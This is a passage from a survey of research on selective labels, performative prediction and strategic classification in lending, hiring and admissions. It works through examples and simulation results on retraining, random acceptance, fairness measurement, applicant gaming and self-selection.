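Valdrighi and colleagues test the method on a simulated lending market based on US credit-score data. In each of 400 rounds, a lender sees 100,000 applicants, described by credit score and race, and accepts those with a predicted repayment probability of at least 50%. The training penalises a difference in average scores between Black and white applicants. After each deployment, credit scores rise for people who are more likely than not to repay and fall for the others. These changes are larger when the model's prediction is higher.

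Because the market is simulated, the researchers can also run a lender that sees every outcome and treat its final model as the stable one. Worst-case retraining ended closest to that model, at a distance of 0.212, with nearly the same loss and gap between the groups. The limits on rejected applicants' repayment narrowed to an average of 16% to 24%.

Training on accepted applicants alone ended further from the stable model. Pooling the accepted cases from the last three rounds gave almost identical results, because the older records are missing the same kinds of people. Another method corrects for selection by dividing by each applicant's chance of acceptance. It diverged, possibly because a cutoff makes that chance zero for everyone below it. A fourth method fills in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions and refits. When the population reacted more strongly, its loss matched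 that of the lender with complete data, although its model was further from the stable one. A lender that cares only about prediction error might therefore gain little by using the worst-case method instead of this simpler one.

The main results also assume that the lender knows L, which is 0.15 in the simulation. The researchers repeated the experiment with wrong values:

| Value of L used | Distance to the stable model | Performative risk |
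|---|---|---|
| 0.075 (half the true value) | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| 0.1125 | 0.187 | 0.336 |
| 0.150 (true value) | 0.212 | 0.336 |
| 0.1875 | 0.241 | 0.336 |
| 0.225 | 0.282 | 0.336 |
| 0.287 (estimated from 2,000 random acceptances) | 0.363 | 0.337 |

The risk barely changes, so in this market the method tolerates errors in L. Setting L too low even brought the model closer to the stable one, because it narrows the limits. But the guarantee then no longer holds, since some applicants' true chances may fall outside the limits, and a real lender couldn't check whether they do.

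A lender with a fixed cutoff also can't learn L from its own borrowers. If people above the cutoff repay 90% of the time, the lender's records would be the same whether people just below it would repay 85% or 20% of the time. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest asking experts for a cautious upper limit on L or accepting some applicants at random to estimate it. Their estimates from random acceptances are deliberately high, averaging 0.457 with 200 people and 0.207 with 10,000. They also assume that repayment follows a logistic curve, which isn't true in the simulation.

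The method therefore reduces the need for exploration but doesn't remove it. A lender that had made 2,000 random loans would already have direct evidence of how well the people it normally rejects repay their loans, and it could use that evidence for more than estimating L.

### Fixed cutoffs and random acceptance

In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) centre their approach on exploration. They study a fixed population and judge a lender's rule by its profit. Each repaid loan earns 1 − c and each default costs c, so a loan is profitable on average if the chance of repayment is above c.

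If two lending rules differ only in how they treat people the lender has never accepted, they earn the same profit when tested on its records, so the lender can't tell from those records which rule is better.

In their illustration, a new bank with c = 0.7 first lends only to applicants above some credit score. It then fits a logistic regression to the results and lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70%. If the initial cutoff is 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting rule is essentially useless no matter how much data the bank has collected. Lower cutoffs can lead to nearly optimal rules.

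So a fixed cutoff can lock in an error, but it doesn't always, because a model trained on people above the cutoff may extrapolate correctly to people below it. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the error is permanent if the first rule is stricter than the best one and no updated rule accepts a type of applicant that the previous rule rejected. The conclusion follows almost directly from the second condition, so the important question is which learning methods satisfy it. Kilbertus and colleagues point to methods that change a model only when it makes mistakes on its training data. If a strict lender's borrowers all repay as predicted, such a method leaves the lender's model unchanged.

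The solution is to explore by giving every type of applicant some chance of acceptance, and to weight each outcome by the inverse of that chance. In the earlier two-band example, the 50 trial loans amount to accepting one in eight members of band B. Each loan represents eight applicants, so from about 40 repayments the lender would estimate 320 in the whole band, which is the correct total.

With c = 0.7, lending to all of band B would earn 320 × 0.3 − 80 × 0.7 = 40 units per round, which the lender forgoes because it wrongly estimates that only 60% would repay. If that estimate had been right, the 50 trial loans would have lost about 5 units. The trial is worthwhile here, but we can tell only because the example specifies B's true repayment rate. A lender deciding whether to run a trial knows the likely cost and can only guess at the benefit.

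Very small trials give unreliable estimates. If a lender accepted one in a hundred applicants from band B, it would make four loans, each representing a hundred applicants. Chance alone would typically move the estimated repayment rate by 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for 50 loans.

The lender can still accept everyone it expects to repay. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a rule that accepts everyone above the cutoff and randomises only below it, with a lower chance of acceptance for lower scores. A fixed schedule, such as accepting every tenth applicant, would also work. Kilbertus and colleagues reject full randomisation as too costly or unethical, since in bail cases it would mean releasing defendants by coin flip.

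They test these rules on synthetic data and on records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. On the COMPAS data, fixed cutoffs did slightly better at first, but after 100 of the 200 rounds the exploring rules had done better in total, even counting the losses from exploration. The exploring rules also produced smaller gaps in release rates between white and other defendants, even without a fairness constraint. The researchers acknowledge that the COMPAS records probably also suffer from selective labels, yet in the experiment they use the records as the true outcomes for everyone.

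These results apply to a population that doesn't react. Valdrighi and colleagues allow for reactions but assume a fixed cutoff, and they leave the combination of random acceptance and a reacting population to future work.

### Measuring accuracy and fairness with missing outcomes

Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a system is working. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

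Fairness measures can completely miss a large gap between groups when they use only borrowers with known outcomes. Equality of opportunity, a common standard, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of acceptance in every group. Suppose the two bands are demographic groups and the lender makes its 50 trial loans. It accepts all 540 people in A who would repay, but only 40 of the 320 in B, a gap of 87.5 percentage points. An analyst who counts only borrowers with known outcomes would find that the lender accepted 540 of 540 in A and 40 of 40 in B, a gap of zero. The same would happen under any rule that accepts at least one person who would repay from each group, because the lender observes repayment only for people it accepts.

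Valdrighi and colleagues prove this in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* and show that filling in the missing outcomes with predictions creates a different error. If fairness is measured by the gap in average repayment between groups, the error depends on each group's rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error among its rejected members. Without trial loans, the lender underestimates B's repayment by 20 points and so rejects everyone in the group. The same underestimate would make the lender's fairness report show a gap of 30 points between A and B when the true gap is 10.

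The proposed algorithm estimates the prediction error among rejected applicants by giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them. It also penalises rules under which accepted and rejected people have too little in common, which encourages exploration. In a simulated lending market, three existing fairness methods that used only accepted cases left true equality-of-opportunity gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points, and a method that ignored fairness left a gap of 38. The new algorithm reduced the gap to 3 points but left the lender with considerably less money. From a starting balance of 1,000, it held an average of 1,246 over the run, compared with 1,625 for the method that ignored fairness.

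The benefit was much smaller in a simulation of admissions to a preparatory course for Brazil's national school exam, where the gap in exam pass rates between groups fell only from 15 points to 12. A version of an existing method that had access to every outcome did no better, because the gap depended mostly on how well prepared the groups were at the start.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, avoid guessing the missing outcomes by asking whether one rule can beat another whatever those outcomes would have been. This question matters under US employment law because a selection practice can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

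They compare rules by the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups and by the gap in acceptance rates. To test an existing rule, they assume that every missing outcome would have proved the rule's decision right. If another rule still makes fewer wrong decisions in both groups, with no larger gap in acceptance rates, it is also better under every other assumption about the missing outcomes. When such a rule exists, their method constructs the one with the largest guaranteed improvement.

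The test is hard to pass. Suppose a bank's model rejects a certain type of applicant, but loan officers have often overruled it, and 55% of all applicants of that type received a loan and repaid it. Even if all the others would have defaulted, rejecting this type is wrong 55% of the time and accepting it is wrong at most 45% of the time. But if the bank had made only the 50 trial loans to band B, the 40 borrowers known to have repaid would be 10% of the band. If everyone else in B would have defaulted, which is the assumption most favourable to the existing rule, rejecting the whole band would be wrong only 10% of the time. To show from the trial that the rule is mistaken, the analyst must also use the fact that the bank chose the 50 borrowers at random.

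The method also requires the lender to have seen some applicants of every type repay and some default, so a lender that has always applied a hard cutoff cannot use it. Liu and colleagues show that if acceptance depends only on recorded features and every type has a real chance of acceptance, the data determine exactly which combinations of accuracy and fairness are achievable. Random acceptance can be designed to meet both conditions.

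## Models of applicants who adapt, invest or stay away

The distribution map D(θ) gives the population each model produces but doesn't explain why people respond as they do. Computer scientists and economists have tried to derive the response from applicants' choices. In their models, people weigh the value of being accepted against the effort or expense of faking a better score, learning a skill or applying at all.

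### Faking a better score

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a school that uses the number of books in the parents' home to predict how well a child will do. The two are closely correlated, but once parents know the rule they can fill an attic with unread books. Hardt and colleagues turn the problem into a game:

1. The institution, which knows what it costs applicants to change their features, publishes a rule.
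2. Each applicant sees the rule and changes their features if acceptance is worth more than the change costs.
3. The institution applies the rule to the changed features. It does well if its decisions match the applicants' original quality.

Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and anyone with at least 50 is qualified. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.1 for each fake point, so nobody fakes more than 10 points. If the cutoff is 50, everyone with a true score of 40 or more passes, assuming that people at exactly 40, who break even by faking, choose to fake. An institution that anticipates this sets the cutoff at 60, which only people with a true score of 50 or more will reach.

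The institution now makes no mistakes. It accepts exactly the people it would have accepted with a cutoff of 50 if nobody could fake. But qualified people between 50 and 60 have to fake points to get in. Someone at 58 loses 0.2 by faking, and someone at 51 loses 0.9, which is nearly the whole value of the place.

An institution that only retrains would stop raising its cutoff before it reached 60. With a cutoff of 50, nearly all the people who report exactly 50 are unqualified, so the institution raises the cutoff to 51, where one in ten is qualified, then to 52, and so on. At 55, half of those at the cutoff are qualified, so it has no reason to go further. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves, in a more general setting, that the stable cutoffs form a range with the most accurate one at the top. In this example, the range is 55 to 60.

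With many features, the best rule can be much harder to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the new profile and a value for the old one. The institution can then rank profiles by how costly they are to reach, and only has to choose a cutoff on that ranking. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a local optimum is also intractable under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

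### Who pays for a stricter cutoff

Milli and colleagues define the social burden of a rule as the average cost to qualified people of doing what it takes to pass. In the example, a fifth of qualified people are between 50 and 60, and their average cost would be 0.5, so raising the cutoff from 50 to 60 raises the burden from 0 to 0.1. Milli and colleagues prove that any rule more accurate than the one an institution would choose while ignoring gaming also has a higher social burden. They argue that institutions should often choose a rule between that one and the most accurate one, and mention universities that drop a test because it costs applicants hundreds of dollars and adds little accuracy.

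The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose a second group of the same size has the same true scores but pays 0.2 for each fake point, so its members fake at most 5. A cutoff of 60 then rejects its qualified members with true scores between 50 and 55. The right cutoff for this group alone would be 55, but that would admit unqualified people from the first group. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies an institution that must use one rule for everyone, as the law often requires.

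| Cutoff | Unqualified people who get in (cost 0.1) | Qualified people shut out (cost 0.2) | Social burden (cost 0.1) | Social burden (cost 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 to 50 | none | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 58 | 48 to 50 | 50 to 53 | 0.064 | 0.128 |
| 60 | none | 50 to 55 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With any sensible cutoff, the errors favour the group that finds faking easier and disadvantage the other. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of features if the effort of faking rises linearly with the amount faked. In this example the institution has no reason to prefer any cutoff in the range, because the errors always cover five points in total. If each further point were harder to fake than the last, the institution would choose the strictest cutoff, which puts all the errors on the group that finds faking harder.

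Paying part of the second group's costs can leave applicants in both groups worse off. If the cutoff is 55 and the institution offers to halve that group's costs, both groups can then fake 10 points, so the institution can raise the cutoff to 60 and make no mistakes. Someone in the second group with a true score of 52 used to pay 0.6 for three points and now pays 0.8 for eight. Nobody in either group is better off, and most of those who were faking are worse off. If the cutoff had been 60 all along, the subsidy would have let in the qualified people in the second group with true scores between 50 and 55.

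Hu and colleagues find the same effect when the institution chooses the subsidy and the cutoff together and accounts for the subsidy's expense. In their example, the institution pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the cutoff from 0.398 to 0.546 on a scale from 0 to 1. They point out that an institution can avoid the harm by keeping its rule unchanged when it introduces a subsidy.

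Groups can bear different burdens even if faking is equally hard for them. Milli and colleagues use 301,536 US credit scores, on which Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Creditworthy Black borrowers therefore tend to need more points to reach a cutoff than creditworthy white borrowers, and the gap in burden grows as the cutoff rises. The scores and repayments are real, but the researchers assumed how hard it is to raise a score, so the size of the gap is hypothetical.

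### Rewarding improvement

All the changes described so far have been gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can get people to improve instead. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. A student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. In a simple version, an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark only.

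If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the final grade and an hour of studying adds 2. If each mark counts for half, studying still adds 2 points but cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the student studies. Cheating or copying adds no more than studying as long as neither mark counts for more than two-thirds of the grade. But if an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points to a mark, it would add 2.5 points to the grade even with equal weights, and no weighting would make studying the better choice.

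Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can induce a given kind of effort exactly when people can't replace it with less effort of other kinds and still do at least as well on every feature. If any rule that rewards higher feature values can induce that effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. For an employer, this favours combining measures that all improve with real skill but that applicants have to fake separately. The employer needs to know how effort affects each measure.

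*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) distinguishes students, who always want a higher grade, from loan applicants, who only need to meet a cutoff. The distinction matters because a cutoff can encourage different behaviour in people at different distances from it. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) study the case where improving is harder than gaming but tends to raise the score further. They conclude that a firm that anticipates applicants' responses sets a stricter cutoff, which leads more unqualified people to improve.

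For example, suppose that under the same 50-point standard, faking now costs 0.3 and adds 5 points, while studying costs 0.6, adds 15 points and makes a person qualified.

| Cutoff | Who studies | Who fakes | Unqualified people who get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 to 45 | 45 to 50 | 45 to 50 |
| 55 | 40 to 50 | 50 to 55 | none |
| 60 | 45 to 55 | 55 to 60 | none |

Raising the cutoff from 50 to 55 makes people between 45 and 50 switch from faking to studying. The only people who still fake are already qualified, as Alhanouti and Naghizadeh describe. But people between 35 and 40 give up, so the number who study doesn't change. At 60, half of those who study are already qualified, and fewer unqualified people improve than at either lower cutoff. A stricter cutoff encourages improvement only up to a point, which depends on how hard it is for applicants to study or fake, and the firm may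 not know this.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also warn that a fairness rule can weaken the incentive to improve if the firm ignores how applicants respond. In the example, lowering a disadvantaged group's cutoff from 55 to 50 would raise its acceptance rate, but members scoring between 45 and 50 would go back to faking. Subsidies work better here than in the gaming models if they reduce only the cost of real improvement. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) finds that large enough subsidies of this kind narrow the gap between groups.

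Applicants who apply repeatedly also have more reason to improve, because a skill is more likely to last than a faked score. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which only improvement carries over to later rounds, so evaluators can encourage a wider range of good behaviour. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) simulates selection in several stages and finds that applicants do best in the long run if they never game. This result depends on stages designed to encourage improvement, which many employers don't have.

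### Beliefs that confirm themselves

People may also decide whether to acquire a skill according to how employers treat their group. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, built the standard model of this. Workers choose whether to become skilled, and an employer sees only their group and a noisy test result. Here is a simplified version with three possible results:

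| Test result | Skilled workers | Unskilled workers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 20% | 0% |
| Pass | 60% | 30% |
| Fail | 20% | 70% |

A job is worth 1 to a worker, and the cost of becoming skilled varies evenly across workers from 0 to 1. The employer gains 1 from a skilled hire and loses 1 from an unskilled one, so it hires anyone who is more likely than not to be skilled. The two groups, A and B, are identical.

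Suppose the employer hires everyone in group A who gets at least a pass. Skill raises a worker's chance of being hired from 30% to 80%, so the half of the group whose cost of becoming skilled is below 0.5 become skilled. Two-thirds of those with an ordinary pass are then skilled, and the employer is right to hire them.

In group B, the employer expects few skilled workers and hires only those with a distinction. Skill raises the chance of a job from 0 to 20%, so only 20% of the group invest. Among those with an ordinary pass, a third are skilled, and the employer is right to reject them. It hires 55% of group A and 4% of group B, and its beliefs about both groups are accurate.

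Fifty trial loans would have shown the lender that it had underestimated how many people in band B would repay. But if this employer hired some members of group B with an ordinary pass as an experiment, two-thirds would prove unskilled, and the result would support its policy. Exploration shows how people perform now, but not how many would have trained if they had expected a fair chance.

The employer would have to commit to the new standard before workers decide whether to train. Once workers had responded, half of group B would be skilled and the employer would earn 0.25 per applicant from the group instead of 0.04. Until then it would lose 0.08 per applicant, because only 20% of the group would be skilled. An employer that retrains its selection system every year could see that loss and go back to the old standard.

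Quotas don't necessarily solve the problem. Coate and Loury prove that affirmative action can itself lead to an outcome in which groups start out equally able but employers correctly see one as less productive. Carlin, Kidd and Pot, in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, call this the "patronising" equilibrium and contrast it with a "benign" one, in which the stereotype disappears. In an extreme case, if an employer met its quota by hiring members of group B whatever their test results, skill wouldn't improve their chances and they would have no reason to acquire it.

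### Employers who plan ahead

*Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) compares employers that anticipate workers' responses with employers that only react to them. The paper calls the setting "reverse causal" because workers change their skill (the outcome), which then changes their test scores (the features). In the faking game, applicants change the features without changing the outcome.

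A reactive employer takes the current share of skilled workers as given and chooses the best cutoff for it. For example, if it loses nothing by hiring unskilled workers, it hires everyone. This removes the reward for skill, so nobody trains. An employer that anticipates this keeps a cutoff that makes training worthwhile.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on wages, profits and the quality of the test, the performatively optimal policy produces a larger share of skilled workers than any stable policy. If the test separates skilled from unskilled workers almost perfectly, and further conditions hold, the optimal policy also leaves little or no gap between two identical groups, while some stable policies leave a gap. An employer with a good test can profit from having more skilled workers in both groups, but a reactive employer does not consider this.

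They then simulated more realistic markets, with many levels of skill and, in some cases, competing employers and groups with different costs of acquiring skill. Employers who anticipated workers' responses still earned more, and workers were usually more skilled. But workers were worse off overall than under stable policies, probably because they bore the cost of the extra skill. When the groups' prospects depended on each other, the two kinds of policy produced similar gaps between groups, so the fairness benefit disappeared.

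### People who never apply

Someone who expects to fail can also save effort by not applying. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models a firm that screens applicants with a classifier and then gives those who pass an accurate but costly test, such as a trial period. The firm publishes the classifier's precision for each group, meaning the share of people passing the screen who are qualified. Candidates don't know whether they are qualified, so they use this figure to estimate their chances.

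If a job is worth 1 and the trial costs the candidate 0.7, members of a group for which the screen's precision is 75% apply, while members of a group for which it is 60% don't. The chance of passing the screen doesn't affect the decision, because people who fail it incur no cost.

This gives the firm a lot of power over who applies. Suppose the share of qualified people in every group is below the cost of the trial, and the firm's model can treat groups separately. Horowitz and colleagues prove that the classifier with the highest accuracy among applicants then leaves only one group applying. The firm achieves this accuracy by deterring everyone who is harder to predict.

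An experiment tested this with simulated applicants based on real data. The dataset had four racial groups, and the trial cost was set at 0.7. An ordinary classifier was 85.2% accurate on those who applied, and three of the groups applied on average. A classifier trained to anticipate who would apply was 91.1% accurate, but only about one group applied.

Requiring the firm to pass the same share of each group limits this power. Groups then apply in order of how many qualified members they have, and the firm can decide only where in that order applications stop. A regulator could move a group up the order by subsidising its trial costs. In the experiment, however, the requirement reduced accuracy to 86.5%, and fewer than one group applied on average, so in some runs nobody applied.

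Horowitz and colleagues point out that a classifier could look fair on its applicants only because it had deterred the groups it would have treated badly. The worst-case method described earlier can't correct for this, because it needs applicants' features, and people who never apply don't supply any.

### Do people behave this way?

Most of these models assume that applicants know the rule, choose the best response to it and face costs that the institution also knows. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Podimata (2025) says that people do adapt but seldom have full information about the rule. The rule may be too complex to understand or a trade secret, and applicants may not know how their features affect one another. Podimata adds that researchers have proposed several models of partial information but haven't agreed on a standard one.

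In the 50-point example, suppose only some applicants in the low-cost group know enough to fake 10 points and the rest report their true scores. A cutoff of 60 rejects every honest applicant with a true score between 50 and 60, while a cutoff of 50 accepts every faker with a true score between 40 and 50. If half of the group fakes, the two cutoffs produce the same number of mistakes. If fewer do, the institution would be more accurate if it ignored gaming and kept the cutoff at 50. Milli and colleagues, who doubt that people respond optimally in practice, suggest raising the cutoff gradually as applicants learn how the rule works.

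Misjudging the cost of faking also puts the cutoff in the wrong place. If a fake point costs 0.05 instead of 0.1, people can fake 20 points, so a cutoff of 60 admits everyone with a true score of at least 40. If it costs 0.2, the same cutoff excludes qualified people with true scores between 50 and 55. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network and found that it beat a standard classifier even when they had the costs somewhat wrong and there was little gaming. That is encouraging, but professional spammers probably behave more like the model's ideal player than first-time job applicants do.

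Keeping the rule secret may not solve the problem, because, as Hardt and colleagues note, outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. In the example, a qualified applicant at 57 who doesn't know that others fake is rejected at a cutoff of 60, while an equally qualified insider fakes the higher score at a cost of 0.3 and gets in.

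The model of self-confirming beliefs assumes that workers know, early enough to train, how much a skill would improve their chances. Somerstep and colleagues say that studies fitting such models to real labour-market data are relatively rare. If members of group B didn't hear that the employer had changed its standard, or didn't believe it, they would have no new reason to train. The employer would keep losing 0.08 per applicant, and its records would make the old standard look right.

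## Simulated populations over many rounds

The models in the last section are simple enough to solve by hand. To study larger populations, researchers take real records, write a rule for how the people in them respond to a selection system, and use both in a computer simulation. They can then see every simulated outcome, including those of rejected applicants, and repeat the simulation with a different lender.

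### Features that shift against the model

Perdomo and colleagues tried out their convergence theorem on 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The lender fits a logistic regression to ten features. Applicants can change three of them: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real estate loans they have. These changes don't affect whether anyone repays, so they are all gaming.

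Let θ be the model's weight on one of these features when it predicts default. An applicant who lowers the feature by s reduces their risk score by θs, at an assumed cost of s²/(2ε). The gain minus the cost is highest at s = εθ, so everyone shifts the feature by ε times its weight, in whichever direction makes them look safer. A larger ε means that features are easier to change, and ε is also the sensitivity in the theorem.

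Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. The theorem guarantees convergence only if ε is below γ/β, which is at most about 0.027 here, and only one of the tested values, 0.01, was low enough. The researchers also tried a method that needs less computation because it adjusts the model by one small step per round instead of fully refitting it. This method also converged for small ε, although none of the tested values met the condition that guarantees its convergence. Retraining may therefore still converge for a lender that doesn't meet the condition.

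In a version with only two features, both changeable, retraining with a small ε ended close to the optimal model. With a large ε, the model swung back and forth, probably because all applicants greatly change a feature that has a heavy weight. The retrained model then puts little weight on that feature, so applicants stop changing it, and the next model relies on it again.

This failure depends partly on the lender's choice of model. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so any one model's scores all move together and the ranking stays the same. A model that could freely adjust its constant term would absorb the shift in a single retraining. Perdomo and colleagues penalise all the model's coefficients, which prevents this. Real applicants are also unlikely to all shift by the same amount. In the earlier example with a 50-point cutoff, only people just below the cutoff had any reason to fake.

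### When more loans lower a group's scores

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether common fairness rules help the groups they are meant to protect. They used the same 2003 US credit scores as Milli and colleagues, and set the population at 18% Black and 82% white borrowers. In their simulation, which runs for one round, an applicant's score rises by 75 points after repayment, falls by 150 after default, and stays the same if the lender refuses the loan.

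Under this rule, a loan raises a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even only at 80%. Loans to people between 67% and 80% therefore help the borrowers on average but lose the bank money, so making the bank lend more can benefit some borrowers.

A bank can also lend to too many people. For example, a group of 100 people might include 20 with a 90% chance of repaying, 20 with a 75% chance, 20 with a 60% chance and 40 with a 30% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

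| Loans made | Average score change across the group | Bank's profit (one repaid loan earns 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | 10 |
| 40 | +14.25 | 5 |
| 60 | +11.25 | −15 |
| 80 | −5.25 | −65 |

A bank that cares only about profit makes 20 loans. The group does best with 40, and even 60 is better for it than 20. With 80 loans, the damage from defaults outweighs all the gains.

Liu and colleagues found this kind of harm in the credit-score data. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring it to approve Black and white borrowers at the same rate lowered Black borrowers' average score. Black borrowers were the smaller group, so the shared rate was close to the one the bank would have chosen for white borrowers alone. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying. It made fewer loans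 to both groups, and equal approval rates no longer lowered Black borrowers' average score.

Equality of opportunity, which equalises approval rates only among people who would repay, did not lower the average in either case. Liu and colleagues prove that it can lower the average in other populations. It can also lead a bank to approve fewer members of the disadvantaged group than it would without a fairness rule.

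They also prove that fairness rules help in a wider range of cases when the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group. In band B, where 80% of applicants would repay, each refused loan would have raised the applicant's score by 30 points on average.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the same data and a similar rule but lets borrowers apply a second time. For an applicant exactly at the bank's break-even point, the first loan earns nothing on average. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they default, the bank refuses them next time and loses nothing more. The bank is therefore better off in the second round for having made the first loan.

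For this reason, a lender can gain by giving fairness more weight. In the credit-score data, for every policy with a small enough weight on fairness, some fairer policy did at least as well in the second round on both the bank's costs and fairness, and better on one of them. The comparison leaves out first-round losses, which are small for applicants just below the break-even point and larger for those further below it.

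The result also depends on whether the lender tries to minimize financial losses or wrong decisions. If it minimizes wrong decisions, it can benefit when borrowers default. It is hard to predict whether someone with an even chance of repaying will repay, but easy to correctly reject someone whose score has fallen very low. The lender's decisions can therefore become more accurate when defaults leave its applicants worse off.

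### Eutopia: wealth and the decision to apply

In both of these studies, everyone applies in every round. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a lending simulator in which the number of applications depends on past decisions. Its 12,000 men and 12,000 women come from the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records that contains no loans. Palit and colleagues predict each person's income bracket from age, education, working hours and capital gains, and convert the prediction into a starting wealth between $10,000 and $200,000. Men begin $13,200 richer on average. The population then follows three rules:

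- Each person always asks for the same amount, typically about $30,000, and always has the same risk of default, between 5% and 25%. Richer people have lower risks, but the spread of risks is the same for men and women.
- A repaid loan adds 17% of its amount to the borrower's wealth. A default or a refusal changes nothing.
- A group's application rate has a base that rises with its wealth relative to the overall average. Each past approval adds 0.3 × e^(−2t) to the rate, where t is the time since the approval, so the boost soon fades.

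With these settings, a group 10% richer than average has a base rate 1.5 times that of a group 10% poorer. If the lender approves everyone, the wealth gap between men and women grows over time from $13,200 to about $3.3 million. Men start richer, so they apply more, receive more loans and become even richer.

The lender uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase a reward. The reward combines profit with either an opportunity fairness goal, which concerns approval rates among creditworthy applicants, or an outcome fairness goal, which concerns the groups' average wealth. Palit and colleagues compare an ordinary learner with a performative one that accounts for the population's response. Each learner trains for 1,000 episodes and then runs for another 3,000, with 200 decision steps per episode. The researchers repeat every experiment ten times.

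The ordinary learner ended up approving almost everyone under most goals. The performative learner's results varied much more:

| Goal | Profit, relative to the profit-only lender | Final wealth gap | Men never given a loan | Women never given a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 100% | $1,181,000, men ahead | – | – |
| Opportunity: shrink the gap | 99% | $1,087,000, men ahead | 24% | 21% |
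| Opportunity: raise the lower rate | 90% | $208,000, men ahead | 26% | 15% |
| Opportunity: raise the sum of the rates | 90% | $535,000, men ahead | 25% | 17% |
| Outcome: shrink the gap, learned weight | 17% | $72,000, men ahead | 0% | 0% |
| Outcome: shrink the gap, fixed weight | 65% | $47,000, men ahead | 1% | 1% |
| Outcome: raise the poorer group's wealth | 17% | $3,082,000, women ahead | 0% | 0% |
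| Outcome: raise total wealth | 63% | $1,956,000, women ahead | 6% | 0% |

Under the opportunity goals, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan. The lender got no reward for serving people it didn't consider creditworthy, so it rejected the riskiest applicants every time. When its goal was to shrink the gap in approval rates, it soon did, and the fairness term then had almost no influence. Men and women had nearly equal approval rates, but men filed almost four times as many applications and received four times as many loans.

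Palit and colleagues say that women gradually stop applying under these goals. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at 5% to 7% and then fell to between 1.8% and 5%, depending on the goal. Applications can't stop completely, because the simulator keeps each group's base rate at or above a quarter of its level under equal wealth. Equality of opportunity compares only people who apply, so it doesn't reflect the decline.

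Under two of the outcome goals, the lender favours women early on, and once they are ahead, the application rule keeps widening their lead. Only the goal of shrinking the wealth gap penalises a lead by either group.

Palit and colleagues conclude that lasting equity requires both an outcome goal and a performative learner. The need for an outcome goal has more support than the need for a performative learner. In an appendix, they report on another ordinary learner, Soft Actor-Critic, which settled on a score cutoff. When its goal was to shrink the wealth gap, it finished with a gap of $8,000 and earned 70% as much as the profit-only lender, better than the performative learner on both measures. They left it out of the main comparison because it chose almost the same cutoff under most goals.

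The main result for the performative learner also comes from the fixed-weight version, which earned 65% of the maximum profit. The researchers chose that weight separately, but for every other goal the lender learned the weight during the run. When the performative learner also learned its weight this way, it earned only 17% of the maximum. The average gaps are small partly because runs in which men finished ahead cancel out runs in which women did. In the learned-weight version, the typical gap in a single run was $252,000.

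A real lender would also have much less information than these learners. The performative learner plans with the simulator's own response rule, and the reward that trains both learners uses each applicant's true risk of default. In effect, training avoids the problem of selective labels.

### When rejected applicants count as fraud

Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, ran an experiment that needs no assumption about how applicants behave. They used more than 500,000 real account applications submitted to a large bank over eight months, about 1% of which were fraudulent. A bank that blocks an application never learns whether it was right, but it commonly records the application as fraud and trains the next model on it. Pombal and colleagues had a label for every application, so they could imitate this practice and count how many applications it mislabeled.

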